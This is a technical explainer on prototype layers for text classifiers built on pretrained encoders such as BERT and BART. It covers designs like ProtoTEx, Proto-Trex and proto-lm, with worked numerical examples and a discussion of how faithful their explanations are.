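# Prototype layers on pretrained transformer text encoders

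## Text classifiers, pretrained encoders and the idea of a prototype

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. It may label restaurant reviews as positive or negative, or mark the sentences in a news article that contain propaganda. In a common design, a large neural network, the encoder, turns the text into a list of numbers (a vector), and a small output layer turns that vector into a decision. A prototype layer replaces the ordinary output layer. It stores learned vectors, called prototypes, each of which stands for a group of similar training texts, and bases the decision on how closely the new text's vector resembles each prototype. A user can therefore look up the training texts behind the prototypes and read them as reasons for the decision, such as that a review was labeled positive because it resembles other positive reviews.

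### From a review to a decision

*Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) uses the review "I really like the good food and kind service here" to demonstrate a prototype classifier trained on Yelp reviews. We first send the same sentence through an ordinary classifier whose encoder is BERT, the model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented in *BERT* (2018).

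A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and adds a special classification token at the start. Each token starts with a vector that encodes its identity and position. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers, twelve in the smaller version of BERT. In each layer, self-attention recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the text, to the left and to the right. The vector for "kind" can therefore reflect that the word comes before "service" and means "friendly" rather than "sort" or "type".

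The last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token, but the classifier needs a single vector for the whole review. Pooling reduces the token vectors to one. Devlin and colleagues keep the final vector of the classification token, which corresponds to no word but has drawn on all of them through self-attention. The other usual choice, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), is to average the token vectors. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses BART, a model that has both an encoder and a text-generating half, and takes the vector of the token that marks the end of the text. The pooled vector is the embedding of the review.

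A linear layer then computes one score per class by multiplying each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight and adding up the products. The "positive" and "negative" classes have separate sets of weights. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If the review scored 3 for positive and −1 for negative, the probability of "positive" would be e³ / (e³ + e⁻¹), or about 0.98. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves the probabilities unchanged.

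This output layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, while the smaller BERT has 110 million parameters, so the decision layer makes up about one part in 70,000 of the model. Twenty prototypes of the same length would hold about 15,000 numbers, still a tiny fraction of the model. The encoder with an ordinary classification layer is the base model, to which any prototype version is compared.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

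BERT is released already trained. Devlin and colleagues trained it on 3.3 billion words of unlabeled text from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens, masked most of these, and trained the model to predict the originals from the surrounding words. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence had followed another in the source. This stage is called pretraining, and it takes most of the compute.

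There are two ways to turn a pretrained encoder into a classifier of reviews. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled reviews and changes all the encoder's weights along with those of the output layer. This takes less computation than pretraining. Starting from the pretrained model, every result in the BERT paper takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that a few thousand labelled examples are typically enough. The alternative is to freeze the encoder and train only the layers added on top. A developer can then compute the embeddings once, store them, and try out many output layers with little further computation.

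Freezing the encoder lowers performance by an amount that depends on which of its outputs are used. Devlin and colleagues tested this on finding names in text, using F1, a score that balances missed names against false alarms. Full fine-tuning scored 96.4 on the development data. The best frozen variant scored 96.1, but it used the vectors of the last four layers and processed them with an additional two-layer network. With the last layer alone, the score fell to 94.9. Devlin and colleagues also warn that the classification token's vector does not meaningfully represent a sentence before fine-tuning, because pretraining used it only to recognise consecutive sentences.

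That warning matters a good deal for prototypes because they depend on distances between embeddings. With a frozen encoder, pretraining and pooling determine which reviews lie close together. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, and because it rewards correct labels, it tends to bring reviews with the same label closer together. Distance then partly reflects how similar two reviews are for the purpose of this classification. Two reviews may end up close together even though a human reader would find little in common between them except that both are favourable.

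Fine-tuned encoders are still useful for classification, even though large language models can classify a review on request. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The encoders were competitive and often better, and their cost and delay were one to two orders of magnitude lower. Both language models now have successors, so the accuracy comparison is dated. The cost difference should last longer, because a generative model must produce its answer token by token even when the answer is a single label.

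### Why the base model is opaque

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Anyone can download BERT's weights, so only the second criterion applies here. The last step of the base model is easy to follow, since one can print all 768 products that went into the score for "positive". But each of these numbers results from twelve layers of computation over all the tokens at once, and none comes with a meaning such as "praises the food", so even this complete record of the decision is of no use to a reader.

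The usual remedy is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained. For a review, the method might colour each word according to how strongly, and in which direction, it seems to have influenced the decision. Rudin objects that such explanations cannot match the model everywhere, since a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. Worse, an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions quite well, and a judge who read it would wrongly believe that the model used race.

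A built-in explanation uses quantities from the decision itself. If a classifier computes its scores from similarities to prototypes, those similarities are part of the calculation, so no second model is needed to estimate them. For this reason, designers of prototype layers call their explanations faithful, meaning that they accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

Friedrich and colleagues compare the two kinds of explanation on a review that their classifier rated as negative. The reviewer complained that the staff could help only as far as their own knowledge went. The post hoc method coloured individual words in the review, while the prototype network returned a training review that begins "They literally treat you like you are bothering them". The training review is easier to read than coloured words, but it is about rudeness and the complaint was about ignorance. A user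 learns that the classifier grouped the two reviews but has to guess what they share.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is most convincing when a person can understand the whole model, such as a three-rule model that predicts reoffending using only age and the number of past crimes. Rudin allows for a spectrum, from fully transparent models to ones whose form is lightly constrained. BERT with a prototype layer on top is towards the lightly constrained end, because BERT's 110 million parameters are as hard to understand as before.

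### Reasoning from cases

The idea of justifying a decision by pointing to earlier ones is much older than these networks. *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning* (Kolodner, 1992) describes case-based reasoning as remembering a similar situation and using it to deal with a new problem. For example, a doctor who sees an unusual combination of symptoms recalls a patient who had similar ones and considers the same diagnosis, and a lawyer argues from precedents.

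Kolodner distinguishes a problem-solving style, in which the reasoner adapts an old solution to new demands, from an interpretive style, in which the reasoner uses old cases to classify or justify. Prototype classifiers use a very reduced form of the interpretive style. They compare the new text with stored cases and carry the labels over. Kolodner's doctor must still check whether the old diagnosis holds for the new patient, but a prototype layer has no equivalent check.

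Kolodner also places the recall of appropriate cases "at the core" of the method. Earlier programs retrieved cases using indexes that their designers had thought about. A prototype network replaces those indexes with an encoder that nobody can interpret, and the encoder determines which cases count as similar.

### Two image networks

The text designs derive from two image networks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built the earlier one, described in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, and tested it on handwritten digits. Its encoder compresses a 784-pixel image into a vector of 40 numbers. The prototype layer measures the distance from that vector to each of 15 prototypes, and a linear layer with softmax turns the distances into probabilities for the ten digits. Each prototype represents a whole image, and a decoder, a network that reverses the encoder, turns it into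 a picture that people can look at.

For a handwritten 6, the three nearest prototypes all looked like sixes with slightly different loops, and one was clearly closer than the other two. The network gave "6" a probability of 99.99%. Its accuracy on the test images was 99.22%, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size. On a small set of car images, where the task was to identify the viewing angle, it was 93.5% accurate, against 94.2% for the ordinary network.

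One of the 15 prototypes looked like a 2, but the weights in the linear layer tied it more strongly to 7 and 8. Li and colleagues point out that the shape resembles a 7 with its tail covered and an 8 with two of its ends joined. That is a reasonable reading, but a user who saw only the picture would have misunderstood how the network used the prototype. Li and colleagues claim only that the method lets people "partially trace the path of classification".

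*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) used prototypes of image parts instead of whole images. Its network, ProtoPNet, learned to distinguish 200 bird species with ten prototypes per species, each representing a small patch such as a head or a wing. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it found one patch that matched a prototypical head of that species, with a similarity score of 6.5, and another that matched a wing, with a score of 4.4. It chose the species using a weighted sum of such scores.

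ProtoPNet has no decoder, because the one in the earlier network failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs. During training, Chen and colleagues replaced each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so that each prototype had a real picture to go with it. Across six underlying image networks, the prototype version's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the ordinary version's to 2.9 points above it.

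### From images to text

Researchers later adapted these two networks to language, according to Wen's *Language Model Meets Prototypes* (2025). Das and colleagues put the whole-image design on top of BERT and BART but left out the decoder, because the reconstruction loss, which trains the decoder to restore its input, made training unstable. Friedrich and colleagues describe a further difficulty. A slightly altered vector can still yield a slightly altered picture, but text consists of separate words, and a point in the embedding space need not correspond to any sentence. Text designs therefore present a prototype by showing the training texts nearest to it.

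The word "prototype" has another meaning in machine learning, which goes back to *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017). In that paper, a prototype is the average of the embeddings of a class's few labelled examples, and it is used to recognise classes that were absent from training. The prototypes in a prototype layer are learned parameters, a class can have several of them, and they are meant for people to read.

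For the review from the beginning, "I really like the good food and kind service here", the classifier of Friedrich and colleagues returned several prototypes. One was a training review that begins "Incredibly delicious!!! Service was great and food was awesome". Its similarity to the new review was 0.84 and its weight in the decision was 3.04, so it contributed 2.55, the product of the two. Another prototype had a similarity of only 0.52 but contributed more, 4.20, because its weight was 8.07. It praises a "Great hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay" and great times with friends, and mentions neither food nor service.

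One question is how much the layer reduces accuracy. Das and colleagues reported no loss against the same encoder without prototypes, but three years later Wen still described a gap between existing prototype classifiers and the original models. Another question is what the layer explains, given that the prototype that counts most can be a text about Mandalay and the encoder alone determines how similar that text is to the input.

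## How a prototype layer turns an embedding into a decision

The review about Mandalay had a similarity of 0.52 and a weight of 8.07. The prototype layer computes the similarity for each new text, while the weight belongs to the linear layer that follows and is fixed after training. Nearly all prototype classifiers have this structure, so the same equations describe them with small changes.

### The general form

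The encoder E turns a text x into an embedding z = E(x). The prototype layer stores m vectors of the same length as z, called p₁ to pₘ, and computes one number for each of them: a distance or a similarity sⱼ between z and pⱼ. A linear layer then combines these m numbers into a score for each class k:

scoreₖ = Wₖ₁s₁ + Wₖ₂s₂ + … + Wₖₘsₘ

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the base model. Training adjusts the weights W, the prototypes, and the encoder unless it is frozen.

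The linear layer usually has no bias, which would add a constant to a class's score whatever the text. Das and colleagues set it to zero so that all information has to pass through the prototypes. A bias could raise a class's score by an amount that no training text accounts for.

In the digit network of Li and colleagues, the prototype layer outputs squared distances, so a negative weight links a prototype to a class. For example, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class "0". The farther an image is from this prototype, the more its score for "0" drops. The network picks the class with the highest score. In the simplest case, each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the others, and the network picks the class of the nearest prototype.

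### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of 768, and a review has the embedding z = (2, 1). There is one positive prototype at (2, 2) and there are two negative ones at (0, 0) and (3, 0). To get a squared distance, subtract the vectors, square each number and add:

- to (2, 2): 0² + (−1)² = 1
- to (0, 0): 2² + 1² = 5
- to (3, 0): (−1)² + 1² = 2

Suppose the positive prototype has a weight of −1 for the positive class, and each negative prototype has a weight of −0.5 for the negative class. All other weights are zero. The positive score is −1 × 1 = −1, and the negative score is −0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = −3.5. The difference is 2.5, so the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + e^−2.5), or about 0.92.

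The difference of 2.5 is the sum of −1 from the positive prototype, +1 from (3, 0) and +2.5 from (0, 0). The largest contribution comes from the prototype that the review resembles least. The result looks sensible because the nearest prototype is the positive one, but an explanation that showed only that prototype would leave out the contribution from (0, 0).

A second review, at (3, 0.2), is almost identical to the negative prototype at (3, 0), and its squared distance to the positive prototype is 4.24. Yet the classifier labels it positive, with a probability of 0.57, because the other negative prototype is at a squared distance of 9.04. That lowers the negative score to −4.54, below the positive score of −4.24. A user who was told that the classifier goes by resemblance would have predicted a negative label.

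### Distances, inverted distances and angles

Several designs convert the distance into a similarity that is high for close vectors and falls towards zero for distant ones. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) uses exp(−d²), where d is the distance, so identical vectors have a similarity of 1. Its classifier, ProSeNet, has a recurrent encoder, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Chen and colleagues used log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) for their bird images, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) also inverts the distance, and is built on BERT, RoBERTa and BART.

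The table shows four measures applied to the two reviews above. The weights are the same size throughout, but positive for similarities and negative for distances.

| Measure | (2, 1) against (2, 2), (0, 0), (3, 0) | P(positive) for (2, 1) | P(positive) for (3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d² | 1, 5, 2 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| d | 1, 2.24, 1.41 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| exp(−d²) | 0.37, 0.01, 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
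| log((d² + 1) / d²) | 0.69, 0.18, 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

Only the squared distance misclassifies the second review. Squaring magnifies large distances, so distant prototypes dominate the score. With inverted distances, a distant prototype contributes almost nothing, so the explanation can safely omit it. Inversion also makes the probabilities for the first review less extreme, but training can correct that by increasing the weights.

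Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores the distance between them. It is the dot product of the vectors (multiply matching numbers and add up the products) divided by the product of their lengths. For z = (2, 1), the similarity is 0.95 with (2, 2) and 0.89 with (3, 0). It is undefined for the prototype at (0, 0), which has no direction.

The measures differ most for a text unlike anything in the training data. For an embedding at (200, 100), squared distances give a score difference of 596.5, so the classifier is almost certain that the review is positive. With exp(−d²), every similarity is practically zero, so both scores are too, and the probability is one half. This is arguably the right answer, but a bias would move the probability away from one half. Cosine similarity treats (200, 100) the same as (2, 1) because they point in the same direction.

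The choice between cosine similarity and distance seems to matter little for accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues compared cosine with unsquared distance on Yelp reviews, using five encoders. Cosine was more accurate with every encoder, but only by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, and for one encoder the gap was smaller than the spread between runs. Snell and colleagues found that distance did much better than cosine when they learned new classes of images from a few examples. Their prototypes, however, are averages of embeddings, and an average minimises the total squared distance to the points it summarises but has no such property for cosine. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, treat the measure as a setting to tune. They found that it made no noticeable difference to how well prototype classifiers withstand small malicious changes to a text, such as misspellings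 and swapped synonyms.

### Why some designs avoid negative weights

When the layer outputs similarities, a negative weight means that resembling a prototype counts against a class. Chen and colleagues call this negative reasoning and consider it less desirable. An example is concluding that a bird belongs to one species because it does not look like another. Each prototype in their network starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. After training the rest of the network, they adjust these weights with a penalty that pulls those for other classes towards zero. Xie and colleagues use the same starting values for text.

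Ming and Qu go further and forbid negative weights, so every explanation is a sum of evidence in favour. For the input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", two prototypes contributed most to ProSeNet's negative classification. The prototype "good food but worst service" had a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1, and "service is really slow" had a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. Together they add 1.45 + 0.33 = 1.78 to the negative score. Both prototypes are easy to connect with the input.

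However, the ban on negative weights changes how the explanation reads but not which classifiers are possible. If we add 0.5 to a prototype's weight for every class, all scores rise by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. Weights of 1 for the prototype's own class and −0.5 for the others are therefore equivalent to weights of 1.5 and 0, and any weight matrix can be made non-negative in this way. For the same reason, a single weight means little by itself. The Mandalay review's weight of 8.07 shows how strongly that prototype favours "positive" only when compared with the same prototype's weight for "negative".

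### The additional loss terms

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model performs. For an ordinary classifier, this is the cross-entropy, the average of −log P(correct class) over the training texts. If the review at (2, 1) is indeed positive, its loss is −log 0.92, or about 0.08.

The cross-entropy loss does not require a prototype to resemble a text. A prototype could end up in a part of the embedding space with no reviews if distances from it helped to separate the classes. Designers therefore add terms to the loss, each weighted by a constant. In the formulas below, z₁ to zₙ are the embeddings of the n training texts.

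The first term keeps every prototype near some training text:

R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − zᵢ‖²

For each prototype, take the squared distance to the nearest training text, then average over the prototypes. The second term exchanges the roles and keeps every training text near some prototype:

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖zᵢ − pⱼ‖²

Li and colleagues introduced R₁ and R₂ and tested removing each one on their car images. When they removed R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. The same failure would be harder to notice in a text classifier, which has no decoder, because there is always a nearest training text to show, even if it is far from the prototype. When they removed only R₂, the prototypes did not cover the range of inputs, and some resembled each other.

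Computing R₁ exactly takes a lot of computation because the nearest text could be anywhere in the training set, so Li and colleagues search only the small batch of examples that the network is processing. R₂ is the quantity that k-means, a standard clustering method, minimises. Minimising it with a frozen encoder can only move the prototypes towards the centres of existing groups of texts, whereas fine-tuning the encoder also moves the text embeddings, so the loss partly shapes the groups that the prototypes represent.

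Sourati and colleagues tried constants of 0, 0.9 and 10 for the clustering term and found that the strongest clustering made the classifier easier to fool with altered texts. The absolute values of R₁ and R₂ are hard to interpret, because shrinking all embeddings and prototypes to a tenth of their size and multiplying the weights by 100 cuts both terms to a hundredth but leaves every score unchanged. Ming and Qu include a penalty on large weights, as do Friedrich and colleagues, which discourages this rescaling.

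R₁ and R₂ ignore the labels. A positive review that lies next to a negative prototype satisfies R₂ perfectly well. Chen and colleagues therefore assign each prototype to a class and use two terms that take the class into account. For whole texts they are:

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖zᵢ − pⱼ‖², over the prototypes of the text's own class

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖zᵢ − pⱼ‖², over the prototypes of all other classes

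Clst draws each text towards the nearest prototype of its own class. Sep has a minus sign, so the loss falls when the nearest prototype of another class moves further away. The review at (2, 1) contributes 1 to the Clst average and −2 to the Sep average. Without Sep, a positive prototype could represent something that both classes share, such as talk about food. Negative reviews about food would then match it too, and other weights would have to compensate. Friedrich and colleagues use both terms with similarities instead of distances.

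Xie and colleagues changed which prototypes the terms act on. For each text, the terms pull the K furthest prototypes of its own class closer and push the K nearest prototypes of other classes away. With a large K, each text attracts many prototypes at once, so they crowd together. In an experiment with 1,000 prototypes, the number with a nearest training text that no other prototype shared was highest at K = 1 and fell sharply as K grew. Accuracy rose slightly, so the most accurate classifier gave slightly worse explanations.

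They also varied the balance between the cross-entropy and these two terms on film reviews. Accuracy was highest when the cross-entropy made up 30% of the total weight. Without any cross-entropy, the prototypes did not help with the task. A share above 30% reduced both accuracy and the quality of the prototypes, so the two additional terms can make the classifier more accurate as well as easier to interpret.

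The last common term keeps the prototypes apart from each other. Ming and Qu found that training often produced near-duplicates once there were more than two or three times as many prototypes as classes. Their remedy penalises every pair that is closer than a threshold:

Div = Σ max(0, d_min − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖)², over all pairs of prototypes

They set d_min to 1 or 2. In the worked example the two negative prototypes are 3 apart, so the penalty is zero. If the second one moved from (3, 0) to (0.5, 0), the penalty with a threshold of 1 would be (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Ming and Qu trained ProSeNet on Yelp reviews with 100 prototypes and compared the prototypes by their similarities to a set of test reviews. Most prototypes had almost the same pattern of similarities when the model was trained without the penalty, but they responded to different reviews when it was trained with it.

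Sourati and colleagues instead reward a large average distance over all pairs of prototypes. This is a weaker safeguard, because one pair of identical prototypes hardly changes an average over hundreds of pairs. Das and colleagues use no diversity term, and their results show that R₁ and R₂ cannot replace one. When they looked up the five nearest training texts for each of their 20 prototypes, they found only 17 different texts out of a possible 100. The number rose to 88 when they normalised the distances, a step explained below.

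### How close the layer is to an ordinary linear layer

A prototype layer with squared distances looks very different from the output layer of the base model, but algebra shows that they are nearly the same. The squared distance expands to:

‖z − pⱼ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2pⱼ·z + ‖pⱼ‖²

The first part is the squared length of the embedding and is the same for every prototype. The second is linear in z. The third does not depend on the text at all. Substituting this into the score of class k gives:

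scoreₖ = Sₖ‖z‖² + aₖ·z + bₖ

Here Sₖ is the sum of the class's weights, aₖ = −2 Σⱼ Wₖⱼpⱼ is a single vector that combines all the prototypes, and bₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ‖pⱼ‖² is a constant. If every class's weights have the same sum, Sₖ‖z‖² adds the same amount to every score, and softmax cancels it. The remaining terms, aₖ·z + bₖ, form an ordinary linear layer. The lengths of the prototypes supply its bias, bₖ, even though the designer left the bias out.

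The weights in the worked example sum to −1 for both classes. The positive score is −‖z‖² + (4, 4)·z − 8, and the negative score is −‖z‖² + (3, 0)·z − 4.5. The difference is:

(1, 4)·z − 3.5 = 2 + 4 − 3.5 = 2.5

This is the same number we found before, computed without distances. The boundary between the classes is the straight line where (1, 4)·z equals 3.5. The review at (3, 0.2) got its odd classification because it lies just on the positive side of this line, which cannot bend around a single prototype.

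If the sums differ, the squared length stays in the difference and the boundary becomes a circle, or a sphere in higher dimensions. For example, changing the weight of (3, 0) from −0.5 to −1 gives a circle around (2, −4) with a radius of about 4.2. The negative prototype at (0, 0) then falls outside the circle, on the positive side, so a review with that embedding would be classified as positive. The head is still a linear layer, but with one additional input, the squared length of the embedding. If all embeddings have the same length, that input is constant and the boundary is flat again.

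With two classes, the number of prototypes therefore doesn't affect what kinds of boundary are possible. Two thousand prototypes reduce to one vector and two constants, just as twenty do. Conversely, any two-class linear layer can be rewritten as a pair of prototypes, and in more than one way, which matters for faithfulness.

Snell and colleagues derived the special case of one prototype per class with a fixed weight of −1. They suggested that this simple classifier works well because the encoder can learn all the non-linearity the task requires. The same applies to a prototype layer on BERT. If a flat boundary separates positive from negative reviews, that is because of how the encoder embedded them.

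For cosine similarity the result is simpler still. Write ẑ and p̂ⱼ for the vectors after dividing each by its own length. The similarity is p̂ⱼ·ẑ, so the score is:

scoreₖ = (Σⱼ Wₖⱼp̂ⱼ)·ẑ

This is exactly linear in the normalised embedding, whatever the weights. With two classes, the boundary is a flat surface through the origin.

### What breaks the identity

Additional prototypes make the classifier more flexible if the layer inverts the distance d, for example with exp(−d²). Each prototype then adds a bump to the score that fades with distance, and a sum of bumps can enclose a small region of the space. The accuracy of Ming and Qu's classifier on Yelp reviews rose steeply with the number of prototypes before levelling off at about 40. Xie and colleagues, who also invert the distance, saw gains up to about 1,000 prototypes.

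The identity also fails if the distance is not squared, because the squared length of z is then inside a square root and can't be separated out. The boundary is then generally curved, which is why the review at (3, 0.2) falls on the negative side.

The score can also be nonlinear when a text has several vectors instead of one. Chen and colleagues' image network compares each prototype with every patch of the picture and keeps only the best match, and one version of Friedrich and colleagues' classifier does the same with groups of words. Even if each comparison is linear, the score as a whole is not, because the best-matching group of words depends on the text.

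Instance normalisation, which Das and colleagues apply to the distances before the linear layer, is a partial exception. For each text, it subtracts the mean of the distances to all prototypes and divides by their standard deviation. The probabilities no longer match those of a linear layer, because the standard deviation varies from text to text. But subtracting the mean removes ‖z‖² even when the weights have different sums, and the division affects all classes equally, so the class with the highest score is the one a linear layer would choose. In the worked example, the distances 1, 5 and 2 become −0.98, 1.37 and −0.39, the score difference shrinks from 2.5 to 1.47, and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.92 to 0.81, but the decision boundary does not move.

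Sourati and colleagues found that prototype classifiers resisted altered texts better than their base models. Tuning and the effect of the additional loss terms on the embeddings are both likelier causes than the one they propose. They argue that ordinary networks separate classes with flat boundaries, which are sensitive to noise, while prototype networks go by similarity to typical examples. But their cosine versions have flat boundaries too, and the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance made no noticeable difference to robustness. The advantage also depended on tuning. On texts altered to fool other models, the prototype versions did better than their base models in about 94% of comparisons with the best settings, but in only 31% when results were averaged over all the settings tried.

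## Four designs that compare whole texts

ProtoTEx, Proto-Trex, proto-lm and GAProtoNet each reduce a text to a single embedding and compare that embedding with learned prototypes. They differ in which parts of the network they train, what they pass to the output layer, and how many prototypes they use, from ten to 1,400.

### ProtoTEx: alternating updates and a negative prototype

Das and colleagues built ProtoTEx to find propaganda in news articles. About 35% of the 21,230 sentences in their dataset contain propaganda, such as name-calling, exaggeration and appeals to authority. The network embeds each sentence with the encoder of BART-large and computes the squared distance from that embedding to each of 20 prototypes.

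The obvious way to train such a network is to add up all the loss terms and update every part at once. Das and colleagues instead alternate between two steps:

- They hold the encoder and the linear layer fixed and move each prototype towards its nearest training sentence, which lowers R₁.
- They hold the prototypes fixed and update the encoder and the linear layer to lower the cross-entropy and R₂, so each sentence moves towards its nearest prototype.

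R₁ and R₂ are computed one class at a time. The distance between a sentence and any prototype of the other class is set to infinity, so a propaganda sentence can attract only propaganda prototypes.

Under this scheme, the cross-entropy loss does not update the prototypes. They only move towards the embeddings of existing sentences, while the encoder learns to separate those embeddings by class. The prototypes therefore summarise groups that the encoder has formed, and the encoder does nearly all the learning about propaganda.

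Alternating may also make training more stable. Sourati and colleagues updated the prototypes and the encoder together, using BERT, ELECTRA and the BART encoder. Training did not converge when they fine-tuned every layer, so they froze all but the last.

One of the 20 prototypes stands for all sentences without propaganda. Das and colleagues added it because the two classes are asymmetric. Negative restaurant reviews have complaints in common, but sentences without propaganda can be about anything. Without this prototype, the network could recognise them only by their distance from the propaganda prototypes.

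Instance normalisation, which ProtoTEx applies to the distances, removes even that clue. With three propaganda prototypes, for example, a sentence at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 and another at 101, 102 and 103 both get the normalised values −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The network therefore cannot separate the sentence that resembles propaganda from the one that is far from all three prototypes. Adding a negative prototype at a squared distance of 50 from the first sentence and 4 from the second makes them easy to separate, because its normalised distance is +1.73 for the first and −1.73 for the second.

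Das and colleagues also tested a simpler version that was trained jointly and had no negative prototype. Its F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the full design. Because the two versions differ in both the training method and the negative prototype, the comparison does not show how much the negative prototype contributed.

The negative prototype is less useful for explanations. On the validation data, sentences without propaganda were closest to the negative prototype, and propaganda sentences were closest to one of the other 19. Every sentence that the network classifies as non-propaganda therefore has the same nearest prototype, illustrated by the same training sentences, regardless of topic.

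For propaganda the explanations are more specific. Das and colleagues rank the prototypes by their distance from the input and show the training sentences nearest to the top ones. One input describes internet sleuths in a "feeding frenzy" over a scandal. The first example shown for it calls an investigation a "witch hunt", which is clearly related. Another example reports that the father of a "Muslim spy ring" handed a USB drive to a Pakistani senator, and its link to the input is harder to see. The label beside it, "Name Calling", comes from the people who annotated the dataset. The network learned only whether a sentence contains propaganda, so the label gives the user a reason that played no part in the prediction.

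Das and colleagues also describe each prototype as a soft cluster, to which every training sentence belongs with a probability inversely proportional to its distance from the prototype. This is a valid way to define a cluster, but the nearest sentence, which is the one the user sees, represents very little of it. For example, if the nearest of about 14,900 training sentences is at distance 1 and all the others are at distance 10, the nearest has a probability of less than 0.1%.

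### Proto-Trex: ten prototypes on a frozen encoder

The whole-text version of Proto-Trex, by Friedrich and colleagues, has only ten prototypes, five per class, and uses cosine similarity. They tested it with Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a version of BERT trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings, and with the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Both encoders produce one vector per text without further pooling. A second version of Proto-Trex compares groups of words.

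Friedrich and colleagues do not state outright whether they froze the encoder, but the evidence suggests they did. They minimise their loss over only the prototypes and the weights of the linear layer, and they write that they optimised "the prototype and classification module". Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.001, more than thirty times the rate that Das and colleagues used to fine-tune BART. In felifri's code, *Interactively Generating Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, the command for the whole-text version has an option called "compute_emb", which suggests that the program computes the embeddings once and reuses them.

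With a frozen encoder, the labels don't affect the embeddings, so a similarity of 0.84 reflects SBERT's general training on sentence meaning. Training on the labels changes only the prototypes' positions and weights.

The loss adds five terms to the cross-entropy. Three are similarity-based versions of Clst, Sep and R₁, one keeps the prototypes apart, and one penalises large weights. Some of the printed formulas don't match the paper's description, which matters to anyone rebuilding the network. Friedrich and colleagues print a minimum over similarities where their description calls for the most similar prototype, which is the maximum. They also clamp the weights to avoid negative reasoning, but the printed formula, min(w, 0), would remove the positive weights instead, even though the weights in their examples are positive.

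Friedrich and colleagues call the product of a prototype's similarity and its weight its importance. For the review that praises good food and kind service, these are the four most important prototypes:

| Prototype (shortened) | Similarity | Weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gem in Mandalay Bay, great friends, great times | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| Incredibly delicious, great service, will come back | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
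| Inviting place, great food, phenomenal service | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| High quality, amazing service, Jayden was attentive | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The Mandalay Bay review contributes almost half of the total, and the review most similar to the input ranks third. Ranking by distance, as ProtoTEx does, would have put the Mandalay Bay review last. That would have given the user a more plausible explanation but hidden the largest term in the sum.

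Reporting the weights to two decimal places overstates their stability. Friedrich and colleagues also let users edit prototypes, and in one test they cut the longer prototype texts to about 15 tokens. Accuracy did not change, but the weight of the "incredibly delicious" review rose from 3.04 to 5.02, and the Mandalay Bay review dropped out of the top four. With cosine similarity, all the prototypes combine into a single vector per class, so weight can shift among five favourable reviews with similar embeddings and leave that vector nearly the same. The importance scores correctly describe the sum that the network computed, but a slightly different training run could have produced the same decisions with other scores.

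### proto-lm: a thousand prototypes

Xie and colleagues' proto-lm first pools the text into a weighted sum of all its token vectors, rather than using one special token. A small learned layer gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If "delicious" scores 2 and two other tokens score 0, "delicious" gets a weight of 0.79 and the others get 0.11 each, whereas plain averaging would give each token a third. The network can also use the weights to highlight words in the input.

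The prototype layer inverts the distances, and each class has the same number of prototypes. Xie and colleagues tried totals from 100 to 1,400 prototypes. They say the network can learn "end-to-end", which would include the encoder, but in describing their experiments they list only the pooling, prototype and linear layers as trained. Their learning rate of 0.000003 would be very low for training new layers on a frozen encoder, so they probably fine-tuned the encoder too.

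Beyond about 1,000 prototypes, accuracy improved very little or not at all. The encoder in this experiment, RoBERTa-large, has embeddings of 1,024 numbers, and Xie and colleagues reason that prototypes beyond that number cannot capture additional useful features.

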